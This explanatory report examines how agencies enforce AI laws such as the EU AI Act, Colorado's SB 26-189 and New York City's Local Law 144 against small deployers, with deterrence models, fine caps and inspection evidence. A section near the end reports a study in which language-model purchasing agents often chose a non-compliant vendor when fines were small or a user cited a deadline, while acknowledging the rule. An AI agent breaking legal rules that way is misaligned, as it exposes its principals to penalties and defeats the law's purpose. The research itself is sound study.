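# Enforcing AI rules on thousands of small deployers: inspections, penalties and escalation

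## Who the small deployers are and what the law asks of them

Public agencies enforce AI laws with inspections, fines, warnings, advice and publicity, much as they enforce rules on pollution and workplace safety. These laws place duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the businesses and public bodies that use them. The builders of the best-known systems are few and easy to find, but the users number in the hundreds of thousands in the European Union alone. Most users are small, and an agency usually has no list of them.

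A small deployer might be a firm with 20 staff that hires a few people each year and has no lawyer or compliance department. It pays a monthly fee for software that reads job applications and scores each applicant, and a manager interviews the highest-scoring ones. The company that built the software is the developer, and the firm is the deployer because it uses the software in its own work.

The EU's AI Act defines a "provider", its term for a developer, as a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both definitions. The US state of Colorado similarly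 distinguishes developers from deployers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as introduced, a firm that buys a general tool and deliberately reworks it into one for hiring decisions becomes a developer itself.

The split matters for enforcement because the developer knows what data trained the tool and where it tends to fail, but only the deployer knows which applicants it turned down and whether anybody read their applications first.

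### How many firms use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 (*One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, The Brussels Times). National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms used AI less than larger ones in every country studied.

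A post on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion platform, estimates that about 283,000 small and medium EU firms use AI. It starts from about 1.54 million firms with ten or more staff and applies 2025 usage rates of 17% for small firms (10 to 49 staff) and 30.4% for medium ones (50 to 249), which gives about 217,000 small and 66,000 medium users. The post promotes a compliance product and labels its model illustrative, so the estimate needs checking. Adding large firms, which make up about 3% of the total and have a usage rate of 55% according to the post, brings the number of AI-using firms to roughly 308,000. That is 20% of 1.54 million, which matches Eurostat's overall rate. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, reports similar national rates for 2025: 17.2% of small firms, 28.6% of medium ones and 57.7% of large ones. The estimate therefore looks sound for 2025, and it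 implies that about nine in ten AI-using firms in that population were small or medium.

The figure of 283,000 is probably too low for 2026. In Germany the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to the national statistics office's November release, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026). In Latvia it rose by 6.3 percentage points to 18.5%, according to the statistics office's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026). If AI use among smaller firms across the EU had grown in the same proportion as in these two countries, the figure would now be between 400,000 and 430,000, though this is a rough extrapolation from two member states.

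Just under 10% of US firms were using AI in August 2025, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. This figure is hard to compare with the European data because the American survey includes firms with fewer than ten staff and, at that time, covered only use in the previous two weeks. It is also more than a year old, and European growth since then suggests the current US rate is higher.

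None of these figures shows how many firms have duties under an AI law. The European figures leave out businesses with fewer than ten staff, which make up the great majority of businesses and are also covered by the AI Act. But much AI use triggers few duties or none. The most common use in Eurostat's 2025 survey was analysing written language. A Eurobarometer survey from October 2026, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), gives a better idea of the sensitive uses. It found that 42% of small, medium and "mid-cap" firms used AI or algorithmic management, a category that includes digital systems for organising staff whether or not they contain AI. Of those users, 36% monitored performance and productivity with them, which is about 15% of all firms surveyed. Such monitoring is close to the worker-management uses that EU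 law treats as high-risk. Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

### What the 20-person firm owes

Three sets of rules show how differently the law can treat the same firm.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California automated-decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts small firms? | No | No | Yes, if below all three thresholds |
| Main duties for hiring tools start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
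| Enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | State attorney general | California Privacy Protection Agency and state attorney general |

The EU Act sorts AI uses by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk ones. Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. A firm that uses a hiring tool must follow the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. These duties were to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a July 2026 amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses.

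Until then the firm has fairly few duties in the EU. It must avoid the banned practices, which include using AI to infer people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. That ban has applied to users as well as sellers since February 2025. The Act's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. They require deployers, for example, to disclose deep fakes and to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is analysing them, but scoring a CV involves neither.

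Every deployer has a duty on AI literacy, whatever tool it uses. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI with an awareness of its risks. The 2024 text required firms to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of it among their staff. Under the amended article in Osborne Clarke's text, firms need only take measures to support its development and do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. An inspector can therefore ask the 20-person firm what training or guidance it gave, but the firm would not be in breach just because a manager still misreads the scores.

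Colorado's law requires more of this firm, and sooner. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 act that never took effect. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, such as one on a job, a loan or a home. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the technology meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that decides who gets an interview would normally qualify. The law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

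The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the firm's duties. The firm must give applicants clear notice of the tool. According to Workforce Bulletin, an employment-law blog, employers will probably put that notice in the job posting or on the careers page. Within 30 days of a decision against an applicant, the firm must send them a plain-language description of the tool's role. Applicants can ask for the personal data used, correct factual errors in it and request "meaningful human review". For at least three years, the firm must keep records that show its compliance.

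The 30-day notice probably accounts for most of the work. If 150 people apply for one job and the scores help to reject 149 of them, the firm owes up to 149 explanations. Human review may be awkward because the bill as introduced defined it as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision and does not default to the tool's output. In a firm of 20, that person may well be the manager who relied on the score. According to the law firm Finnegan, the right to review extends only as far as is commercially reasonable.

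Small deployers also depend on their suppliers for information about the tool. From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review. Under the introduced text, a deployer must pass on certain details about the tool only to the extent that the developer has supplied them.

Finnegan also lists what the new law dropped from the 2024 act: the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports to the attorney general. This makes the law much lighter for a firm without a compliance department. Without routine reports, the attorney general also loses one way of learning who the deployers are.

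The detailed rules came late. The attorney general has to adopt them before 1 January 2027 and filed a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. That draft includes sector-specific examples of the notices and factors for deciding when human review is commercially reasonable (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on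 "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this does not bind the office later and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber speaks for businesses that would bear the costs, but on this point its complaint seems fair, particularly for a firm that cannot afford a lawyer to guess at the final wording.

A lawsuit complicates the start date further. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over the 2024 act, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on its side. In April 2026 the parties agreed to freeze enforcement, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado approved the freeze in its *Minute Order* (2026). The attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. The freeze also covers any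 replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted to file its request. Under these terms, the 20-person firm owes its notices from 1 January, but the attorney general can act only on violations from some later date in 2027, or on none if xAI wins.

In California the same firm would probably have no duties under the automated-decision rules. These are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests that Zweifel-Keegan lists: annual gross revenue above about $28 million (the official figure for 2027 was still to come in November), personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A firm with 20 staff could meet one of these tests, for instance as a data broker, but most would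 not.

California's definition is also narrower than Colorado's. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside the definition by having someone who understands the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. In the Eurobarometer survey, only 2% of firms fully automated decisions. If American firms are similar, the definition excludes most of them, whatever their size. Businesses that remain covered must give notice before using the tool, explain on request how it reached its output, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. They need not offer an opt-out or appeal for hiring tools that assess only the ability to do the job and work without unlawful discrimination.

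### Who checks

Each EU member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which will supervise most deployers. The Act requires governments to give them adequate staff and money but does not specify how much. In California, the privacy agency shares enforcement with the attorney general. The ballot measure that created the agency guarantees it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for all its work under the state's privacy law.

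Colorado offers the most exact figure for enforcement resources. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* gave the Department of Law $46,190 for fiscal year 2026–27, assuming the act would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can also draw on its existing consumer protection lawyers. Even so, the legislature evidently did not plan for routine visits to deployers, and nearly all of them will never have an official check whether they comply.

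Two traditions of thought about regulation give different accounts of why a firm would do that. The first is deterrence. Its modern form owes much to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that potential offenders weigh what they gain from breaking a rule against the chance of punishment and its severity. On this view, the 20-person firm skips its notices if sending them costs more than the expected penalty, which is the probability that the agency finds and acts on the violation, multiplied by the penalty. Researchers distinguish specific from general deterrence. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it. For example, the attorney general fines the 20-person firm, and the firm starts sending notices. General deterrence is the effect on other firms that hear about it, such as a competitor across town that reads of the fine and starts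 sending notices too. An agency that can reach very few firms has to rely mostly on general deterrence.

The other tradition, cooperative compliance, is based on the observation that many firms break rules because they do not know them, misunderstand them or lack the means to follow them, and a fine does little about ignorance. Agencies in this tradition first advise and persuade firms and encourage them to report their own mistakes, keeping punishment in reserve. In *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), the sociologist Keith Hawkins described how English water pollution officers negotiated with polluters over long periods and treated prosecution as a last resort. The two traditions differ in their view of the typical violator, and the 20-person firm could fit either one. It may never have heard of SB 26-189, or it may have read about it and decided that nobody would check.

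AI laws are too new for their own record to settle this. The usual comparison is with environmental and workplace safety agencies, which for decades have had far more sites to oversee than inspectors to visit them. In the early 2020s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration counted about 1,850 inspectors, including those of its state partners, for more than 8 million worksites, or over 4,000 sites per inspector. These agencies also oversee many small businesses, and they have kept long records of inspections and penalties that researchers can compare with later injuries or emissions.

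The comparison is weaker in some respects. A factory has an address and often a permit and a chimney, but a subscription to a scoring tool can't be seen from the street. An injured worker knows about the injury, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved if the deployer skips its notice. Many of the environmental studies also cover large industrial plants with compliance staff, so their results apply less directly to a firm of 20 people.

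## What a fine does to a small firm's decision

Suppose the 20-person firm would have to spend $10,000 a year to follow the rules on its hiring tool. The money would pay for notices, explanations to rejected applicants and the hours a manager spends reviewing disputed decisions. If the firm ignores the rules, it saves the $10,000 but risks a fine.

An owner who cares only about money compares the cost of complying, c, with the expected penalty. If p is the detection probability over the year and F is the fine, the firm pays F with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected penalty is

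(1 − p) × 0 + p × F = pF

The firm therefore complies when c is less than pF, so the fine has to be larger than c/p. With a detection probability of 1%, only a fine above $1 million would persuade this owner.

This is a simple version of the rule in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 essay). The original uses expected utility, which accounts for attitudes to risk, while this version uses only amounts of money.

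The owner can apply the condition to each duty separately. Posting a notice on the careers page might cost $100, which a fine of just over $10,000 would justify at a 1% chance of detection. Human review costs far more, so the same owner might post the notice and skip the review. A smaller fine is enough to justify a one-off cost than a recurring one of the same size. A firm that puts off a one-off $10,000 job for five years runs the 1% risk five times, so its chance of being caught is about 4.9% and a fine of about $204,000 is enough. Most of Colorado's duties recur with every vacancy, so the annual version of the condition fits them better.

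In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the detection probability. Since inspectors are expensive and a larger fine costs the state little, the cheapest policy seems to be to inspect rarely and fine heavily. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the probability matters more than the punishment, and that no prominent theory explained why. For small firms, part of the explanation may be that they can't pay large fines.

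### A firm can only lose what it has

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cause accidents but own less than the damage they might have to pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The same reasoning applies to fines. If the firm has assets W, the most it can lose is F or W, whichever is smaller, and the condition for complying becomes

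c < p × min(F, W)

Raising the fine above W, the value of what the firm owns, has no further effect, so deterrence requires a detection probability of at least c/W, where c is the cost of compliance. For a firm that owns $200,000 and would spend $10,000 on compliance, that minimum is 5%. If the detection probability is 1%, the firm's expected penalty can't exceed $2,000, whether the legal fine is $1 million or $50 million.

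An agency that rarely inspects can still deter a large company with a heavy fine, because the company can pay it. A small firm can't pay a fine that large, so the agency has to find more violations or make compliance cheaper.

W is hard to measure. The owner of a limited company can lose the company's assets and its future income, which may be worth more than the assets. A sole trader can lose personal savings and a house. An owner can also lower W deliberately, for instance by borrowing against the company's assets on terms that give the lender first claim to them.

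Fear of ruin, by contrast, makes an owner more willing to comply. Economists often model a cautious person by valuing wealth at its logarithm, so that each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. Suppose an owner's whole wealth is the $200,000 in the firm, and the fine is $150,000. An owner who weighs only expected costs would spend $10,000 on compliance if the chance of detection were at least 6.7%. The cautious owner would spend it at 3.7%, which is considerably lower but still well above 1%.

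Shavell also compared strict liability, under which firms pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, with a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Firms with limited assets start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under the negligence rule, because proper care frees them from liability.

For example, suppose a careless firm has a 5% chance each year of having to pay, and a careful one still has a 2% chance under strict liability. Care then lowers the risk by three percentage points, so if it costs $10,000, it is worthwhile only for a firm with more than about $333,000 to lose. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing, so care lowers the risk by five points and is worthwhile for a firm with more than $200,000 to lose. A fine for breaking a specific AI duty resembles the negligence rule, since a firm that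 complies owes nothing. This is an argument for fining small deployers for missing notices or logs, which an agency can check directly, instead of relying on liability for any harm their tools cause.

### The caps in AI laws

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets three maximum fines, each with a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for most firms and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the EU's legal definition of an SME includes financial limits as well as staff numbers. Turnover must be below €50 million for medium-sized firms and below €10 million for small ones, with alternative tests based on the balance sheet.

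| Violation | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum for an SME with €2 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | 7% | €140,000 |
| Deployers' duties for high-risk systems, transparency duties and most duties of developers | €15 million | 3% | €60,000 |
| Wrong or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million | 1% | €20,000 |

For SMEs, the limit is almost always the percentage rather than the fixed sum, because a firm would need a turnover of €500 million before 3% came to €15 million.

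For the 20-person firm, this limit is lower than its assets. Suppose it has a turnover of €2 million, owns €200,000 and would spend €10,000 a year meeting the duties for its hiring tool. The largest possible fine for ignoring them is €60,000, so a fine deters the firm only if the detection probability is above about 17%. If its assets were the only limit, the threshold would be 5%. At 1% detection, the expected penalty is at most €600. That might still persuade the firm to tell applicants about the tool, which is cheap, but probably not to pay for proper oversight.

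These figures are also maximums. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act lists what an authority must consider when it sets a fine, including the violation's seriousness and duration, the number of people affected, whether it was intentional, what the firm gained and whether the firm reported it. Governments must also take into account the economic viability of SMEs. A first fine for a careless small deployer will therefore probably be well below €60,000, and a smaller fine needs a proportionally higher probability of detection to deter the firm. At €15,000, that probability would be 67%.

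AI literacy, the one duty that applies to every deployer, is in none of the three tiers of violations, so national law determines whether neglecting it carries a penalty. Many deployers are public bodies, and each member state decides whether and how far its own can be fined.

The third tier may give firms a reason to mislead inspectors. A firm with a €2 million turnover that admits it kept no logs risks a fine of up to €60,000. If it lies and the authority finds out, it risks at most €80,000, assuming the authority imposes both maximum fines. A firm that considers only these sums would lie if it thought the chance of being caught was below 75%. The Act allows authorities to reduce this temptation by giving large discounts for honesty.

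The Digital Omnibus extended part of the SME rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fine for breaching deployers' duties fell from €15 million to €4.5 million. The extension does not cover banned practices. A medium-sized firm with a turnover just under €50 million faces a maximum fine of about €3.5 million for a banned practice, which rises to €35 million once the firm outgrows the SME definition.

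Colorado's approach limits the total fine much less. The 2024 act that SB 26-189 replaced relied on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately. Ten missing explanations could therefore cost the firm $200,000, which is everything it owns. If it sent none of the 149 explanations it owed for one vacancy, the theoretical maximum penalty would be almost $3 million. Since the firm can't lose more than it owns, the chance of detection needed to deter it would be 5%, less than a third of the European figure.

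### Other ways to design a penalty

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the form and size of a sanction as two of the basic questions of enforcement. For small deployers, the form may matter more because the size soon reaches a limit.

A fixed fine is simple but affects firms very differently. A fine of €60,000 is 3% of annual turnover for a firm with €2 million and 0.003% for one with €2 billion. Setting fines as a share of turnover corrects for this only roughly, because turnover is neither profit nor wealth. If the smaller firm keeps 5% of its turnover as profit, a 3% fine takes 60% of a year's profit. A consultancy with the same turnover and a 30% margin would lose 10% of its annual profit.

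Daily penalties grow for as long as a violation continues. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office charge up to 5% of average daily turnover per day, but only to the firms it supervises directly, mainly developers of general-purpose models and very large platforms. If national authorities could charge the same rate to a firm with €2 million in annual turnover, the penalty would be about €274 a day and would reach €60,000 after 219 days. If the penalty starts only when an authority orders the firm to comply, the firm can wait for the order and then comply at once, so the penalty speeds up correction without deterring the original violation. If it starts on the first day of the violation, firms that go undetected for longer owe more, which partly offsets a low chance of detection.

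An agency can also order a firm to stop using a system. Osborne Clarke's text defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use after deployers already have it. Such an order protects applicants immediately and works even against a firm too poor to pay a fine. How well it deters depends on how much the firm needs the tool. If the scoring software saves the 20-person firm €8,000 a year, a 1% chance of being caught and losing it for a year has an expected cost of €80. For a small online lender whose whole business depends on automated credit scores, the same order could mean closing down.

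Another option is to make owners pay personally. If the firm has $200,000 and its owner has $300,000, W rises to $500,000 and the detection probability needed to enforce a $10,000 duty falls from 5% to 2%. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the degree that the party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The owner of a 20-person firm can usually control what the firm does. But personal liability removes the protection that limited companies exist to provide, and it seems harsh for a missing notice. Criminal penalties can deter people with no money, but Shavell points out that they are costly for society to impose. They would be hard to justify for most deployers' duties.

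Governments could also require firms to carry liability insurance. In Shavell's model, this works well if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and sets premiums accordingly. If the insurer can't, fully insured firms take no care, which is worse than having no insurance. An insurer could easily check whether a careers page mentions the hiring tool, but would have much more trouble checking whether the manager reads applications before rejecting people. Insurance would also have to cover damages to applicants and not fines, since a firm that can insure against fines has little reason to avoid them.

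The remaining option is to require a minimum level of assets. A further benefit of both asset and insurance requirements is that victims can recover more of their losses (Shavell 2005). According to the 1986 article, however, asset requirements exclude too many firms. Its example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners willing and able to pay the $100,000. The requirement would be even harder to defend for AI hiring tools, because only larger employers would be allowed to use them.

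### What penalties did to firms of different sizes

The evidence on penalties by firm size comes mainly from workplace safety. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) linked injury claims in Pennsylvania with employment records and the results of inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It covered single-site manufacturing firms with more than ten employees from 1998 to 2005. Injuries fell by an average of 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty. The study found no such effect after inspections without a penalty, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

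The study gives no support for assuming that penalties work on small firms, but it doesn't show that they fail either. It provides no evidence on the smallest businesses, because its sample left out firms with ten or fewer employees, and its "fewer than 20" group covers only firms with 11 to 19. Injuries in that group are also rare. If three in every 100 workers are injured each year, a firm of 15 has an injury about once every two years, so researchers would need a great many of these firms to detect a fall of a fifth. Older estimates, for 1979 to 1998, showed larger effects in smaller plants than in large ones. The 20-person firm is at the lower edge of the range in which the study found an effect.

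The comparison between inspections with and without penalties needs similar care. OSHA penalises firms where it finds violations, so firms without a penalty often had less to fix and their injuries had less room to fall. The penalties may therefore not explain the whole difference in injury reductions. The Department of Labor's *Research Synthesis* (2014) graded 27 studies of OSHA's work on the strength of their causal evidence and their relevance to the agency's current decisions. Only one, which was not the Pennsylvania study, had both moderate causal evidence and strong relevance.

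Penalties may also work by drawing managers' attention to safety in general, an effect the formula does not describe. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) studied manufacturing sites with fewer than 250 workers between 1992 and 1998 and found that inspections with penalties prevented injuries beyond the kinds that the cited safety standards cover. If managers only weighed the expected fine against the cost of complying, a fine for an unguarded machine should mainly prevent injuries from unguarded machines. If penalties do work through attention, even a modest fine could change how the fined firm behaves, but it might have little effect on firms that were not inspected.

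*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 publications from Europe and North America. In the pooled results, inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injuries than uninspected ones. Breaches of safety rules were an estimated 32% lower, though the margin of error just included no effect. The review also reports that inspections worked better with high penalties but not with low ones, which fits the deterrence account better than the idea that any penalty is enough. Many of the studies covered dangerous industries such as construction and manufacturing, where an owner can see what the rules are for. A small office with a hiring tool may take the rules less seriously.

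OSHA has since lowered its penalties for small employers. In July 2025, it extended the 70% reduction for firms with up to 10 employees to those with 11 to 25, which had previously received 60%. It also introduced a 15% reduction for employers that fix a hazard immediately and set a 20% reduction for those with no recent serious violations. At the 2025 maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation, the larger size reduction alone lowers a 20-person firm's penalty from $6,620 to $4,965.

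At a detection probability of 1%, this change lowers the firm's expected penalty from about $66 a year to about $50. An owner who calculates the expected penalty will hardly notice the difference, because the amount was already tiny. The effect could be larger if penalties work by getting managers' attention and a smaller penalty gets less of it. The change is too recent for an evaluation like the Pennsylvania study, which followed injuries for two years after each inspection.

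### Should small firms pay less?

Supporters of lower fines for small firms mostly worry about whether those firms would survive. A €60,000 fine is an unpleasant expense for a company with 5,000 staff, but it could close a firm of 20, and its employees would lose their jobs over a mistake they didn't make. Small firms also tend to affect fewer people. A firm that rejects 149 applicants has done less damage than one that rejects 100,000 with the same tool, so it seems fair to fine it less.

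The threat of a heavy fine could also persuade small firms to avoid useful software altogether, and much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of 20 people as for a firm of 2,000. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for app and technology companies, reports members' concerns that the Act's high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify extending the relief to small mid-caps on similar grounds. They state that these firms face administrative burdens like those of SMEs and should not suddenly come under the rules for large enterprises when they grow.

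But lower fines don't reduce these burdens. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the relief for smaller firms leaves many substantive requirements in place. A firm that complies still pays the full €10,000, and the lower maximum helps only firms that break the rules. If the aim is to help small firms use AI lawfully, simpler duties or free templates would do more than smaller fines.

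The main argument against lower fines is that they weaken deterrence where it is already weak. Shavell's model implies that parties with few assets take too little care and engage in risky activities too often, because they don't bear the full cost of the harm. Capping fines below a firm's assets makes this worse. It also gives larger companies a reason to hand risky work to small contractors, such as screening job applicants through a recruitment agency with five staff. A low cap is also unfair to competitors that spend money on compliance.

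How much the cap matters depends on the detection probability. For the firm with €200,000 in assets and a €10,000 compliance cost, no fine is large enough to make complying worthwhile below 5%, and the capped fine is large enough above 17%. Between those figures, the firm would comply only if the fine could exceed the cap. For a duty that costs €300, that range is 0.15% to 0.5%. If agencies find very few violations, abolishing the cap would do little to increase compliance with expensive duties, though it could help with cheap ones.

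The percentage cap gives the same protection to a firm that never heard of its duties and to one that deliberately ignored them. This suggests keeping the maximum high and lowering the actual fine for firms that made an honest mistake and corrected it, as Article 99 already allows. Higher penalties for repeat offenders would also distinguish between these firms.

### When an AI agent makes the choice

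A small deployer may soon leave some of these decisions to software. AI agents already order supplies and compare vendors. When a firm uses one for purchasing, the effect of a rule about which products the firm may buy depends partly on how the agent responds to it.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a purchasing bot in a simulated company and choose one of five vendors for toner cartridges. The bot's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. In its strictest wording, the regulation required vendors to have a certificate in environmental management. The cheapest vendor without the certificate charged $2,800 and the cheapest with it charged $5,200, so complying cost an extra $2,400.

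In some versions the instructions also described the enforcement: a small fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely but possible" audit, a medium fine of $4,800 with a "possible" one, or a large fine of $7,200 with a "likely" one. The bots never saw numerical probabilities, but the researchers assigned the phrases 20%, 50% and 80% for their own analysis, which gives expected penalties of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. A buyer who followed Becker's condition would break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and comply under the large one.

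With the strict wording and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven models, while the other five stayed at 100%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one, roughly as the condition predicts. When the instructions only stated that a regulation existed, half the models complied less once they had information about weak enforcement. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, fell from 93% to 40%.

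More surprisingly, a small fine was often worse than no fine, whereas in Becker's condition it is always at least as good. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it, apparently because they came to see the fine as a price. If the comparison holds, a firm that pastes a summary of the law into its agent's instructions should perhaps leave out the size of the penalty, especially if the law has reduced it for small firms.

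Adding to the instructions that a peer company had been fined sharply raised compliance in some models. With the small fine, compliance rose from 8% to 92% in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini. This looks like general deterrence, and an agency would only have to publicize its fines to use it. Learning that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in two models.

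Ordinary office pressure affected the models' compliance at least as much as the law did. Under the small fine with neutral wording, no model complied with the law more than 9% of the time when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. Explicitly telling the models to obey the law regardless of users' requests improved compliance, but only one model recovered completely.

The experiment used one rule, one purchase and 25 attempts per condition, so single percentages can be off by about ten points in either direction. Most of the models were open-weight, none was among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer models may respond differently. The instructions also told the bot to be cost-conscious, which is realistic but pushes it towards the cheap vendor.

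In 96% of the violations that the researchers classified, the agent's message mentioned the regulation but recommended an uncertified vendor anyway. An inspector who obtained these messages could show that the firm's own system had flagged the rule before the purchase. Fines under the AI Act depend partly on whether a violation was intentional or negligent, so a similar record about a hiring tool could lead to a larger fine.

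## How an agency finds deployers and their violations

Before an agency can fine the 20-person firm, it has to learn that the firm uses a hiring tool, establish that the law covers that use, and find that the firm broke a rule. The chance of catching a violator is the product of the chances of success at these three steps. Suppose an agency knows about 30% of the firms that score applicants with software, can show that the law applies to half of those, and spots a missing notice in 20% of the remaining cases. It then catches 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% of violators. Hiring more people to look for missing notices could raise this to 15% at most, because 85% of violators would still escape at the earlier steps.

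New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It has enforced the law since July 2023 and has had trouble with every step.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, sets no minimum firm size. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

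The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

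The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. The Rules of the City of New York set standard amounts of $375 for the first, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 after that. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is each missing notice. If the 20-person firm used an unaudited tool on ten days, it would owe $13,725 under this schedule. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum for a full year at $547,500. These are large sums for a small firm, so low penalties probably don't explain much of what followed.

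The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied on complaints to enforce the law. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, the summary or the notices. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative and gave applicants no right to sue for violations. In the law's early months, a spokesperson told Law360, a legal news service, that the agency had received no complaints.

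This agency does get complaints under the city's other worker protection laws. It received 1,311 in 2023, including 612 under the law on paying freelancers, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Data 2023*. Unlike an unpaid freelancer, an applicant who never got a notice usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the required documents. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that had open jobs in New York at the time.

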